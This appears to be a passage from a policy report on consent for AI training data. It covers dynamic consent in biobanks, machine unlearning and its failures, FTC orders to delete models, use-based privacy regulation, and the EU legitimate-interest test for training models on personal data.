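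RUDY showed a similar pattern. *The RUDY study platform* (Javaid, Forestier-Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports 380 participants after almost two years. One had withdrawn and two had changed their consent, both to broaden it. By April 2020, RUDY had 2,708 registered patients, according to *The practice of active patient involvement in rare disease research using ICT*.

### Understanding, drop-out and cost

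None of these projects has shown that dynamic consent improves understanding. In the heart disease project, people who used CTRL did no better or worse than others on measures of genetic knowledge, trust, satisfaction and regret. The sample was too small to detect anything but a large difference, and most users did not watch the short introductory film to the end. CHRIS staff thought that their film had improved understanding, because participants asked fewer and more precise questions afterwards. That is plausible, but participants may also have asked fewer questions because they were less curious.

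An older experiment suggests that explaining the options can change what people consent to. *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* describes a randomised trial with 323 participants in genetic research, 84% of whom at first agreed to let anyone see their genetic data. After researchers explained all the options, including release only to approved scientists, 53% still chose open access. An interface that stored only the first answer would have recorded many choices that people changed once they knew the alternatives.

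Few people drop out of these projects, but it is hard to credit dynamic consent for this because none of the projects compared similar people with and without it over a long period. *Decentralized Biobanking Pathway to Precision Medicine* describes a recent American pilot in which 405 of about 600 people invited to use a biobank app completed the set-up, and nobody left the biobank during the following year. The app let donors follow what happened to their own samples, which may explain the high uptake. Low withdrawal also does not mean that participants were active. Only one person withdrew from RUDY, but adults completed only about 57% of the first questionnaires.

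There is even less evidence on cost. The first version of CTRL took a year from start to launch, and the team has offered the software to other projects. In CHRIS, the film cut the time staff spent explaining the study from about 20 minutes per person to five. But a project has to pay for security, updates and staff for as long as it keeps the data. In their evaluation of CTRL, Haas and colleagues called for studies of cost-effectiveness.

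*Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research* describes how an expert group considered dynamic consent for research on brain organoids, which are small clusters of brain tissue grown from donated cells. The group declined to recommend it widely because the evidence of benefit was too weak and the costs were worrying. It also predicted that scientists would avoid cells whose donors might withdraw them during an experiment.

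### What carries over to commercial AI

A chatbot company could copy the software fairly easily. It already has accounts, email addresses and a settings page, so it could tell the woman with the rash about a planned training run and ask to use her conversation. *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data*, a 2026 proposal for digital mental health services, calls for a separate opt-in to AI training and treats consent as a continuing process.

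The institutions around the software are harder to copy. In a biobank, a committee rejects bad studies before participants hear of them, so a careless "yes" carries limited risk. RUDY gives patients seats on the bodies that decide who may use the data and what the study collects. A company that trains a model on its users' conversations usually has no independent committee to approve the project, and its managers want the data. Without independent review, frequent, well-designed requests could produce more of the careless agreement that critics of consent complain about.

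CHRIS participants meet staff, receive news about the research and may learn something about their own health. Someone who asked a chatbot one question two years ago has little reason to read the developer's emails about training. Even in medical studies, participants rarely change their choices. If patients with a heart condition do not return to a site about their own genes, chatbot users are unlikely to be more attentive in supervising AI developers.

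Many people whose data train AI have no account with the developer. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) reports interviews with people who had written research blogs or volunteered in online communities and later realised that their work was training AI models. They would have refused if asked. One saw the choice as leaving the community or letting developers use her data. Private conversations also complicate consent, because they contain other people's words. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) points out that existing consent rules do not account for data that several people share, such as a group chat.

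A preference attached to the original record is also easily lost. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that common ways of preparing data obscure its origin, and that text generated by one model can become training data for another.

Health policy in Europe is also moving away from asking individuals about each study. Under the European Health Data Space regulation, whose main rules on secondary use apply from 2029, public bodies will issue permits for research on health records in secure computer systems. *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* (Phuyal, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) concludes that dynamic consent will be most useful where people contribute their own data, for example through health apps. On that view, it is better suited to the rare-disease patient who wants to offer her chatbot conversations for research than to text copied from the web.

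Dynamic consent depends on the organisation needing the data again. A biobank returns to its stored samples for each study, so a participant who refuses can keep hers out. An AI developer needs a user's conversations only for training, so asking her about each later use of the model is pointless unless her refusal could have an effect. It is useful to ask her before each training run. If she withdraws consent afterwards, the effect depends on whether the developer can remove what the model learned from her conversations.

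### Why deleting a record does not change the model

Training adjusts a model's numbers in steps, and each step starts from the result of the one before. If the woman's conversation shifts the numbers slightly at one step, every later step starts from a slightly different model. The conversation's effect therefore mixes with the effects of all the text that came after it, so a developer cannot simply subtract that effect.

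Developers usually apply a withdrawal of consent only to future models. When Anthropic introduced a training setting for users of its chatbot Claude in 2025, it explained that switching the setting off would keep their chats out of future training, but not out of training already under way or models already trained. A developer can also add a filter to a finished model to block answers containing a certain name. This can help prevent a particular disclosure, but the model itself stays the same, and someone with a copy of it can remove the filter.

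The GDPR lets people withdraw consent, but Phuyal and colleagues note that it does not explain what a controller should do after training a model on their data. The answer depends partly on whether the model itself counts as personal data, which lawyers dispute.

For an ordinary user, the remaining effect may matter very little in practice, since a model is unlikely to repeat one chat among millions and would answer much the same without it. But some people will want to withdraw because they object to the product and do not want to contribute to it, even slightly.

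### Retraining the whole model or a part of it

The surest way to remove a conversation's influence from a model is to delete the conversation and train a new model from scratch on the remaining data. For a large model, this is too expensive to do each time a user withdraws a conversation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Developers do train new models regularly, so a company can eventually comply by excluding withdrawn data from its next full training run, but people may keep using the old model for years.

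*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2021) proposed a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), which takes less computation than retraining the whole model. The developer divides the training data into shards and trains a small model on each one. The system then combines the models' outputs, for example by majority vote. Because each record influences only one model, the developer needs to retrain only that model after a withdrawal.

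Slicing reduces retraining further, because the developer feeds each shard to its model in stages and saves a copy of the model after every stage. If the withdrawn record entered at the fourth stage, training can restart from the copy saved after the third.

Suppose a company divides a million conversations into ten shards of 100,000, and each shard into five slices of 20,000. In a simplified version, the company trains one model per shard, using each slice once and in order. If someone withdraws a conversation from the first slice, the company has to repeat the training on all five slices, but only on one if the conversation was in the last. The average is three slices, or 60,000 conversations.

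| Method | Conversations to process again after one withdrawal | Share of full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| Ten shards | 100,000 | 10% |
| Ten shards of five slices, on average | 60,000 | 6% |

The saving shrinks when many people withdraw. If the company handles ten requests together, they will affect six or seven of the ten shards on average, so sharding alone saves only about a third of the work. With 50 requests, the company will probably have to retrain every shard. In experiments with several requests at once, Bourtoule and colleagues made retraining 4.63 times faster on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers. On a much harder image task, retraining was 1.36 times faster.

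SISA also makes the models weaker, because each learns from a fraction of the data. This matters little for predicting purchases, but it matters more for a language model, which gets much of its ability from learning from an enormous body of text. Running ten large models to answer one question would also be expensive.

FlexOlmo, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, adapts the idea to larger systems. Each organisation that owns data trains a separate module on its own computers, and the developers combine the modules with a model trained on public text. Anyone running the model can leave out a module without retraining the others. A hospital could withdraw all its records almost at once this way, but it would have to retrain its module to remove a single patient's records, because they would share that module with everyone else's.

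### Approximate unlearning and its failures

Approximate unlearning changes the finished model and avoids most of the retraining. In a simple version, the developer reverses the training method on the unwanted text, adjusting the model's parameters so that it is less likely to produce that text. The developer also trains the model on other text to limit the damage to its general abilities. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed for a new training run.

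Ideally, nobody could distinguish a model that has been made to forget a text from one that never saw it. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a test of this called *TOFU*. They invented 200 authors, so that the model could not have learned about them anywhere else, and trained it on 20 questions and answers about each. They then tried to make the model forget some of the authors and compared it with one trained only on the others. None of the basic methods they tried worked well.

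A model that has been made to forget a text may still show signs of having been trained on it. *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods of making models forget news articles and Harry Potter books. Most reduced the model's ability to repeat the text or answer questions about it. With all but one, however, an outsider could still work out from the model's behaviour which texts it had been made to forget, sometimes because the model gave them an unusually low probability. The methods also tended to damage the model's general abilities, and they worked poorly when requests came one after another, as they would at a company with millions of users.

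Several teams have since recovered supposedly forgotten material. Companies often round a model's numbers so that it runs on cheaper computers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this rounding can undo unlearning. With methods designed to preserve general ability, models kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average before rounding and 83% after it. The unlearning had changed the numbers so little that they often rounded to the same values as the originals. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, restored forgotten material by briefly training models on loosely related public text. In both cases, the unlearning methods had mostly hidden the information instead of removing it.

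A more promising technique is to train a fresh model to imitate the answers of the model that went through unlearning. The new model learns the behaviour in those answers, but little of the knowledge that unlearning suppressed without erasing. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that a version of this technique resisted attempts to recover the removed abilities about as well as full retraining on filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the compute. The paper tested the removal of broad abilities, such as arithmetic, so its results do not show that the technique would work for one person's conversation. Even with the saving in compute, each removal would also be far too expensive to carry out on request.

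Even perfect removal can create a privacy risk. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, considered an attacker who has copies of a model from before and after data was deleted. By comparing the two, the attacker could extract more of the deleted text than from the old model alone. This is a particular problem for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the earlier copies.

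Removing a person's data also cannot stop a model from making inferences about them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing what the model produces, and argues that neither guarantees the other. A model that has never seen the woman's conversation could still guess from her next one that she is depressed. Preventing that would require limits on what the company may ask the model to do.

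### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission avoids the technical problem by ordering companies to delete whole models. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and has sometimes required companies to give up what they built with improperly obtained data. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data and had already gone bankrupt, covered both the data and the algorithms derived from them.

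The 2021 case against Everalbum dealt with consent more directly. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the commission, it told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they switched the feature on, but for most users the feature was on by default and they could not turn it off. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. The company had used faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses. In the settlement, it agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, noted that the commission had previously let companies keep technology that owed much of its value to wrongly obtained data.

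Later orders followed the same approach. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built with data it had collected through a weight-loss app from children without their parents' permission. In 2023, the commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement banned the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them.

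These orders give companies a stronger reason to obtain data properly than a rule that only makes them delete the data if caught. A company that can keep the model may regard a fine as the price of training it. But the orders punish misconduct, and a user who agreed freely and later changed her mind cannot demand one. The models in these cases also had narrow purposes, so deleting them harmed few people besides the companies. If one in ten thousand of the conversations used to train a general-purpose model had been used unlawfully, a regulator would have to decide whether that justified destroying a system millions of people relied on. A company that keeps good records of its training data and saves earlier versions of its model could instead offer to return to a version from before the unlawful data was used and retrain from there.

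## The view that law should regulate uses instead of collection

The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders depend on how a company obtained its data. Supporters of use-based rules think legal limits should depend more on what the company does with the data. Such rules allow particular uses, forbid them or set conditions on them, regardless of consent. The strongest version would largely replace limits on collection with limits on use, while milder versions would keep both.

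### Why supporters focus on use

In *Information Accountability* (2008), Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues imagine a woman called Alice whose three-year-old has a severe chronic illness. She buys books about it, searches the web and joins online groups for parents. Later she applies for a job and is turned down. She suspects that a background check picked up her online activity and marked her family as a likely health expense.

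Weitzner and colleagues think the employer caused the harm by refusing Alice the job. A lawyer might instead ask whether the bookshop, the search engine or the chat service had promised to keep her activities secret, which they think looks for the harm in the wrong place. Alice may be happy for other parents to know about her child, and she would lose their company if hiding were her only protection. Weitzner and colleagues also doubt that secrecy is achievable, since the same facts are often available elsewhere or easy to infer. They propose "information accountability", in which people can find out how an organisation used information and hold it responsible for misuse.

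The benefits of data can also appear long after collection. *Notice and Consent in a World of Big Data* (Cate and Mayer-Schönberger, 2013) drew on discussions that Microsoft had sponsored the year before. A working group then turned the ideas into a proposed rewrite of the OECD guidelines, *Data Protection Principles for the 21st Century* (Cate, Cullen and Mayer-Schönberger, 2014). The proposal lists valuable uses that nobody had planned when the data was collected, such as searching internet queries for signs of dangerous drug interactions or flu outbreaks. However, Google's flu tracker greatly overestimated the 2012–13 season, and Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015. Unplanned uses can turn out to be less valuable than they first seem, so a law that weighs benefits should require evidence of them.

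The most prominent endorsement of this idea came from PCAST, a council of scientists and executives that advised President Obama. PCAST's *Big Data and Privacy* (2014) distinguishes between those who collect data, those who analyse it and those who use the results. Collectors often can't tell what their data will reveal. A camera in a home alarm records far more than it needs to detect a burglar, and someone may later combine its pictures with other data or analyse them with software that doesn't exist yet. PCAST therefore recommended that policy focus more on "actual uses" and less on collection and analysis. Landau (2015) makes the related point that sensors gather so many small pieces of information that giving notice of each makes little sense.

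Mayer-Schönberger, a supporter of this view, called informational self-determination "a formality devoid of meaning and import" in a speech reported by the privacy professionals' association IAPP in *At DPC*. The German court that recognised the right also treated the use of data as decisive, but it never concluded that collection could go unregulated.

### How a usage-based rule works

A supermarket chain that records what its loyalty-card holders buy could use the records to plan its stock or to predict which customers are pregnant, as Target did. It could also sell the records to an insurer that wants to set individual premiums.

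Lawmakers or regulators would begin by classifying these uses. Cate and colleagues would have them weigh the likely benefits, the likely harms and the safeguards in place. A use with little or no likely harm needs only basic protections. A use likely to cause significant harm is forbidden, and anything in between is allowed with protections that match the risk. A country might classify the supermarket's options like this:

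| Use of the purchase records | Possible rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding how much milk to order | Permit | Totals for each shop are enough, and no customer is treated differently |
| Setting a customer's insurance price | Forbid, or permit with notice and a right to correct errors | A wrong guess could cost her money for years without her knowing why |
| Predicting pregnancy | Forbid, or permit only if she has asked for it | The prediction could reveal something she has told nobody |

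The insurance and pregnancy cases are harder than the table suggests. Cate and colleagues give "physical injury or loss of life" as examples of harm serious enough to justify a ban, so their principles would probably allow both uses with safeguards unless a country decided otherwise. Their definition of "harm" also excludes the reasonable impact of accurate and relevant data on a person. An insurer could argue that this exclusion covers a higher premium for someone who buys forty cigarettes a day.

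When the rules would apply depends on the definition of "use". Cate and colleagues include inferring new personal data, so the rules would apply as soon as the supermarket calculated who was pregnant. PCAST includes only events that can have adverse consequences for people, and doubts that regulators could control "mere inference" that nobody publishes or acts on. Under PCAST's definition, the supermarket could give every customer a pregnancy score, and the rules would apply only when it sent out the vouchers for nappies.

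After classifying the uses, the chain would attach machine-readable limits to the data. Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft's chief executive and a member of the PCAST working group, suggested putting personal data in a "wrapper" that controls what software may do with them. PCAST wanted the limits to be tamper-proof and to stay with any copies of the data. Software would also have to work out limits for new data derived from existing data. Last week's total sales of nappies could have loose limits because the figure doesn't describe any individual, but a list of probably pregnant customers would need strict ones.

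Regulating use also requires audits, for which each computer system would log who used which records and for what purpose. Weitzner and colleagues describe software that would compare the logs with the rules and show whether a particular use, or a chain of inferences, was allowed. Finally, there have to be penalties, because PCAST thought that technical measures would achieve little without them as violators and protectors kept outwitting each other.

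People would still have some say over how their data is used. PCAST suggested that a customer could adopt a set of privacy preferences drawn up by an organisation she trusts, such as the American Civil Liberties Union or Consumer Reports, and companies would have to respect them. Cate and colleagues would keep consent only where people have a real choice and can understand its consequences.

Parts of this system existed in 2014. American intelligence agencies used files with built-in rules on access and use, and PCAST thought such technology could spread within five years if there was enough demand. But *Data Minding*, a reply to Mundie in *Foreign Affairs*, pointed out that people had been proposing wrappers for a decade without much success. AI training adds another difficulty, because a label that stays with a file when it is copied does not carry over to what a model learns from it.

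### The American credit reporting law

Supporters have a working example in the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which is older than most data protection law and regulates the agencies that compile files on people's debts and payments. Weitzner and colleagues call it a "worthy model" because it lets agencies gather and analyse a great deal of data but restricts how anyone may use the reports.

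Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, agencies may supply a report only for a permissible purpose. *Comments on PCAST Report* (Hoofnagle, 2014) lists the main ones as granting credit, assessing a job applicant, underwriting insurance and meeting a legitimate business need in a transaction the consumer started. Weitzner and colleagues mention only credit and employment, which is too narrow. The act forbids any purpose it does not list. This makes it stricter than most proposals for big data, which would let companies do anything the law has not specifically restricted.

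The act also gives people ways to discover and challenge misuse. They can get a free copy of their file every year from each national agency and dispute mistakes, which the agency must investigate or delete within thirty days. A lender or employer that rejects someone because of a report must tell that person and name the agency. If Alice's employer had bought such a report, she would have had more than a suspicion. The employer would also have needed her written permission, so even this law relies on consent in places.

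Hoofnagle, a privacy law scholar at Berkeley, accepts that the act brought transparency and fairer procedures. Before 1970, agencies collected gossip about people's drinking, their sexual orientation and whether they lived with a partner outside marriage, and some investigators made things up. Much of this stopped. He attributes this to the duty to verify disputed information or delete it, since nobody can verify gossip. If he is right, one of the clearest successes of the leading usage-based law came from a rule that worked like a limit on collection.

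The record on enforcement is poor. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission sued all three big credit agencies for not answering their phones. More than a million calls to Experian and Trans Union had gone unanswered, and a year later Equifax was fined again for the same failing. In a study of 1,000 consumers carried out with the commission, 26% had errors in their files serious enough to affect their credit scores. Correcting the errors would have made borrowing cheaper for 5% of the consumers. Trans Union regularly merged the files of Judy Thomas and Judith Upton, two strangers whose social security numbers differed by one digit.

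Credit reporting agencies have also broken the restrictions on use. Equifax sold data on people behind on their mortgages, and it ended up with companies marketing to people in financial distress. Equifax and its customers paid $1.6 million in 2012 to settle the resulting cases. Trans Union sold lists for targeted marketing and argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the sales. An appeals court disagreed, but the dispute went on for years.

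Hoofnagle's evidence ends in 2014, and later cases do not suggest that the problems have gone away. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now shares responsibility for the act, ordered Equifax to pay $15 million over how it handled disputes. An earlier case concerned a TransUnion product that checked people against a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers by name alone. The Supreme Court decided in 2021 that 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses could sue for damages over the false alerts. Another 6,332 people with alerts in their files could not, because TransUnion had not sent those alerts to anyone. The majority, like Weitzner and colleagues, located the harm in what happened to the information after the company had it.

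*A Model Regime of Privacy Protection* (2006) reported that many data brokers had found ways to avoid the act altogether by staying outside its definitions. The bureau proposed bringing more of them under the act in December 2024 but withdrew the proposal five months later.

Critics of regulation draw a different lesson from this history. *Information Regulation Hasn't Worked*, published by the Cato Institute forty years after the act, concludes that federal rules cannot fix such problems and presents this as a warning to supporters of broad privacy laws. Neither Cato's argument nor Hoofnagle's shows that consent would have worked better. People who have missed payments have good reason to hide this from lenders, so a credit file that depended on consent would omit the facts lenders most need. The act's failures are a much better argument for stronger enforcement than for requiring borrowers'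 consent.

### Genetic data and the EU's banned practices

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids health insurers to use genetic information in deciding whom to cover or what to charge, and forbids employers to use it in decisions about staff. It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. If a test shows that a woman has a gene that raises her risk of breast cancer, the Act stops a health insurer from using the result to deny her coverage or charge her more, but it does not stop a life insurer from doing so.

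The act also restricts collection by generally barring employers from asking for genetic information. In a case decided in 2015, a company asked two workers for cheek swabs to find out who kept defecating in its warehouse. Their DNA didn't match, and they sued and won, even though the company had not been looking for signs of disease. A rule against discriminatory use alone would have given them little basis for a claim.

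O'Reilly's *In the age of connected devices* describes both American statutes as "command and control" regulation, in which the government decides which uses are acceptable. It contrasts them with newer proposals that tend to leave this decision to industry.

The EU's AI Act is closer to the older approach. Article 5, as adopted in 2024, banned eight practices from February 2025. These include scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, predicting purely from a profile that someone will commit a crime, and using biometric data to infer a person's religion or sexual orientation. Consent is no defence to these bans, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act allows a longer list of high-risk systems under conditions on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. That list includes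 systems that price life and health insurance, so an insurer's model could still use the supermarket's data if the seller and the insurer also complied with data protection law.

One of the eight bans is about collection. It forbids building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. Lawmakers evidently wanted to prevent another database like Clearview's instead of waiting to see how it would be used.

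Article 5 does little to protect the woman with the rash. It bans software that infers people's emotions, but only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A chatbot company that estimates a customer's mood from her typed messages meets neither condition, so the ban doesn't apply to it.

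### Rules for inferences and for trained models

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a rule for that kind of estimate in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that European law gives people much weaker rights over conclusions about them than over data they supplied. In a 2014 case about residence permits, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that applicants could see the personal data in their files but had no right under data protection law to the officials' legal analysis. The court did not think data protection law was meant for checking whether officials had reasoned well.

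Their right would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage someone's reputation, or are hard to verify yet used for important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

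Under this test, whether the company could justify estimating from the woman's chats that she was depressed would depend on its purpose. If it wanted to show her a helpline number, it might be able to justify the estimate, provided the software was accurate enough. It would have much more trouble justifying the same estimate for advertising, however accurate the software was. This is an improvement on PCAST's version, under which the estimate would not be regulated until someone acted on it. The weakness is that although a statistician can test whether a prediction is reliable, someone has to judge whether it is "acceptable", and at first that would be the company that wants to make it.

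EU law has moved a little toward regulating uses. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if lenders rely heavily on the score. The agency that calculates the score is therefore subject to the rules on automated decisions, even if the lender makes the final decision on the loan.

In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), Rainer Mühlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that data protection law does little to control how a model is used once it has been trained, because the model often contains no data that the law treats as personal. Suppose a hospital trains a model on recordings of psychiatric patients, with their consent, to detect an approaching relapse. An insurer then acquires the model and runs it on people who phone for a quote. The patients consented only to the hospital's project, in which the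 callers had no part.

Under purpose limitation for models, developers would have to state a model's purpose before training it, and neither they nor later owners could use it for anything else. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think this would also address the power companies gain from possessing models, a power that affects many more people than those in the training data. The GDPR already covers the insurer's processing of its callers' voices, but each caller would have to find out about it and object. A limit on the model would let a regulator stop the transfer before anyone phoned.

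The proposal suits narrow models like the hospital's better than general-purpose ones. If a chatbot's developer may state its purpose as "answering questions and assisting users", the limit excludes almost nothing. If the law requires a more specific purpose, it comes close to banning general-purpose models. As a compromise, the law could list forbidden purposes, as some developers already do in their licences. The licence for BLOOM, a language model that an international research group released in 2022, forbids using it to give medical advice, among other things. But anyone can download BLOOM, and the group has no practical way to see what people do with their copies.

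### Harm that needs no misuse

The most direct objection is that an organisation can cause harm just by holding data. In *Why Collection Matters*, Brookman and Hans (2013) name five risks: outsiders may steal the data, employees may snoop, the company may change its plans, the state may demand access, and people who feel watched may behave more cautiously. Of these, the company fully controls only its own plans, and those can change if it goes bankrupt or gets a new owner. They mention a Google engineer who read teenagers' chats and contact lists and used what he found to manipulate them. Google had not approved this use, so a list of approved uses would not have stopped him.

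A much larger example came in 2017, when hackers took data on about 147 million people, including social security numbers, from the credit agency Equifax. American prosecutors have since charged members of the Chinese military with the theft. The Fair Credit Reporting Act restricts the purposes for which credit reports can be used, but those restrictions did not constrain the hackers.

Brookman and Hans consider government access arguably the most serious risk, because a company can be legally required to hand over data however good its internal rules are. PCAST answers that the law can forbid the government from using data in particular ways. That helps while the law is in force, but a later government can repeal it, and the data will still exist.

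Weitzner and colleagues share the concern about people feeling watched, and hope that a reliable remedy for misuse would reassure them. Brookman and Hans reply that ordinary users cannot see a company's internal controls. This seems right insofar as a person knows that nobody is analysing a message she has kept to herself, but has to trust an audit she will never read once she has sent it.

Helen Nissenbaum's objection applies even if no one misuses the data. Nissenbaum (2017), in *Deregulating Collection*, rejects what she calls "big data exceptionalism", the popular position that the benefits of big data are incompatible with limits on collection. Schneier (2016), in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*, reports a lecture in which she based her case on domination, an idea from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. One person dominates another if he has the power to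 interfere in her life, even if he never uses it. A company gains that power over someone when it collects a detailed record of her life.

Supporters of usage-based rules could answer that Pettit objects to unchecked power, and that enforceable rules on use are a check. That is reasonable in principle, but it makes the dispute depend on whether anyone can enforce the rules, and the history of credit reporting is not encouraging.

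### Detecting misuse and updating the list

Drawing on years of involvement in privacy lawsuits, Hoofnagle writes that rules on use are very difficult to enforce. Companies often cannot identify which employees had access to customer data, so they cannot tell how those employees used it. PCAST's distinction between analysis and use would make enforcement harder, because a company could defend itself by saying that it had only analysed the data. Hoofnagle asks how PCAST would classify the conduct Edward Snowden alleged, in which intelligence staff passed round sexually explicit pictures that their agency had intercepted. No official made a decision based on the pictures, but the people in them would hardly feel that their privacy was intact.

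American companies can also claim that a restriction on use violates their freedom of speech. Trans Union made this argument and lost, but in 2011 the Supreme Court accepted a similar one and struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescription records for marketing drugs. Hoofnagle thinks limits on collection would avoid this defence.

Weitzner and colleagues would address the problem of detection with compulsory logs. They also note that most laws work without perfect enforcement, since people generally follow rules when they know someone may check later. But a log mainly helps against companies that keep it honestly. An outsider can notice that an app asks for her location, but she would need access to the company's systems to learn that it had used it to guess her religion.

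Lists of forbidden uses also go out of date, because companies invent uses faster than parliaments can ban them, and each new use is legal until it is banned. The Fair Credit Reporting Act avoids this by listing the permitted uses and forbidding the rest. But then a valuable use that nobody foresaw is illegal until the legislature adds it. That is very like the purpose limitation that supporters of use regulation wanted to escape so that there would be room for unforeseen uses.

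Cate and colleagues try to avoid this problem by weighing benefits and harms each time. Companies would do much of the weighing, at least until governments had defined the categories. *So Glad You Didn't Say That*, a reply to Mayer-Schönberger published by IAPP, objects that his plan leaves the company to decide which secondary uses are acceptable. This is slightly unfair to the text of the principles, which ask each country to settle these matters in an open process, but companies probably would make those decisions while the process dragged on.

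### Industry support, and keeping both kinds of limit

Companies that depend on data have supported the idea from early on. Microsoft, where Cullen was a manager, organised the discussions behind the revised principles and asked the Oxford Internet Institute to convene the working group. It also announced its support when the principles came out. PCAST's working group included Mundie and Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman. Schneier (2014), in *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions*, calls the campaign a lobbying effort by American business. He guesses that companies fear limits on collection more than limits on use because they expect to loosen limits on use gradually once they have the data.

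The credit law offers some support for that guess. Since 1996 it has expressly allowed lenders to buy lists of people to send firm offers of credit, unless those people opt out. An argument can be sound even if it suits the people who make it, so Microsoft's involvement doesn't weaken Alice's case. But the proposals' origins are a reason to look closely at their definitions, such as PCAST's exclusion of analysis and the exception for "reasonable" harm.

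Many participants in the debate, including Schneier, want limits on both collection and use. Brookman and Hans ask only that lawmakers consider people's interest in limiting collection, and accept that other interests will sometimes outweigh it. Even Cate and colleagues would ban collection through deception or in ways people could not reasonably expect. Weitzner and colleagues, writing about government data mining, call for rules on use in addition to limits on access and collection.

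Limits on collection and limits on use suit different data. Where a service can work without certain data, a ban on collecting them is easier to check than a limit on their use, and it leaves nothing to steal. *Data Minding* makes the general point that organisations "cannot abuse or lose control of" data they never had. But the chatbot company needs the woman's message to answer her, so only a rule on use can stop it from guessing that she is depressed.

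Rules on use help a user less when the use is training an AI model on her conversation. If a regulator permits the training, she can keep her conversation out only if the law also gives her a right to object.

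## AI training without consent under the EU's legitimate-interest test

In the EU, private developers often use legitimate interest as the legal basis for training AI on personal data. People have a right to object when a company relies on this basis. The company carries out the balancing test itself, and regulators and courts can check its conclusion, usually afterwards.

The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many American technology companies because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. In September 2024 it asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) how the test applies to AI, since the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB replied with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which starts from the premise that the GDPR does not rank its six legal bases, so a company does not have to try consent before relying on legitimate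 interest.

### The three steps

Suppose the woman with the rash has written a public blog about hiking since 2012. A developer she has never dealt with copies it, along with millions of other web pages, to train a language model.

The developer needs an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify, so a commercial developer should have little trouble with this step. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), even a developer that has not decided how people will use a general-purpose model can describe the aim of the project, such as whether it is commercial or scientific. Regulators still expect some detail about the type of model and what it should be able to do. But legitimate interest allows more open-ended plans than consent does, which is much of its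 appeal to AI developers.

The training must also be necessary for that interest. Regulators ask whether using the data will serve the purpose, and whether the developer could achieve it just as well in a less intrusive way. If a model trained without personal data would do, using personal data is unnecessary. Otherwise the developer may still have to choose its sources more narrowly, replace names with codes or use artificial data. A developer doesn't need any one person's blog to build a chatbot, so it has to argue that it needs a very large amount of ordinary text, which is full of personal data. The necessity test therefore makes more sense for the dataset as a whole than for any one person's contribution to it.

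The next step is the balancing test, which weighs the developer's interest against the woman's interest in controlling what happens to her writing. Much like the German court in 1983, the Board also counts the risk that people will censor themselves, here because a model might help someone identify them. The weight of her interests depends on how sensitive the data are, how the developer collected them and what the consequences for her could be. Large-scale, indiscriminate copying and the difficulty of removing personal data from a trained model both count against the developer.

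Her reasonable expectations matter too. The Board thinks she can expect AI developers to use her posts if she publishes on a platform that lets anyone copy them and warns users about it, but not if the platform blocks automated copying and forbids AI training. A privacy notice alone does not make a use expected. The Board does not say whether it judges her expectations on the day she wrote a post or the day of the training, which makes a difference because in 2012 hardly anyone outside the field had heard of language models.

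A developer that would otherwise fail the balancing test can add safeguards beyond those the GDPR requires, such as skipping pages that need a login, publishing a list of the sites it copied, and letting people object before it collects anything. In one of the Board's examples, a company that gathers voice recordings from the web to build a voice generator, and does nothing to prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. In another, a company building a text model would generally pass if it used only freely accessible content that people had clearly made public themselves, respected copyright, limited memorisation and harmful outputs, named its sources, and made it easy for people to exercise their rights.

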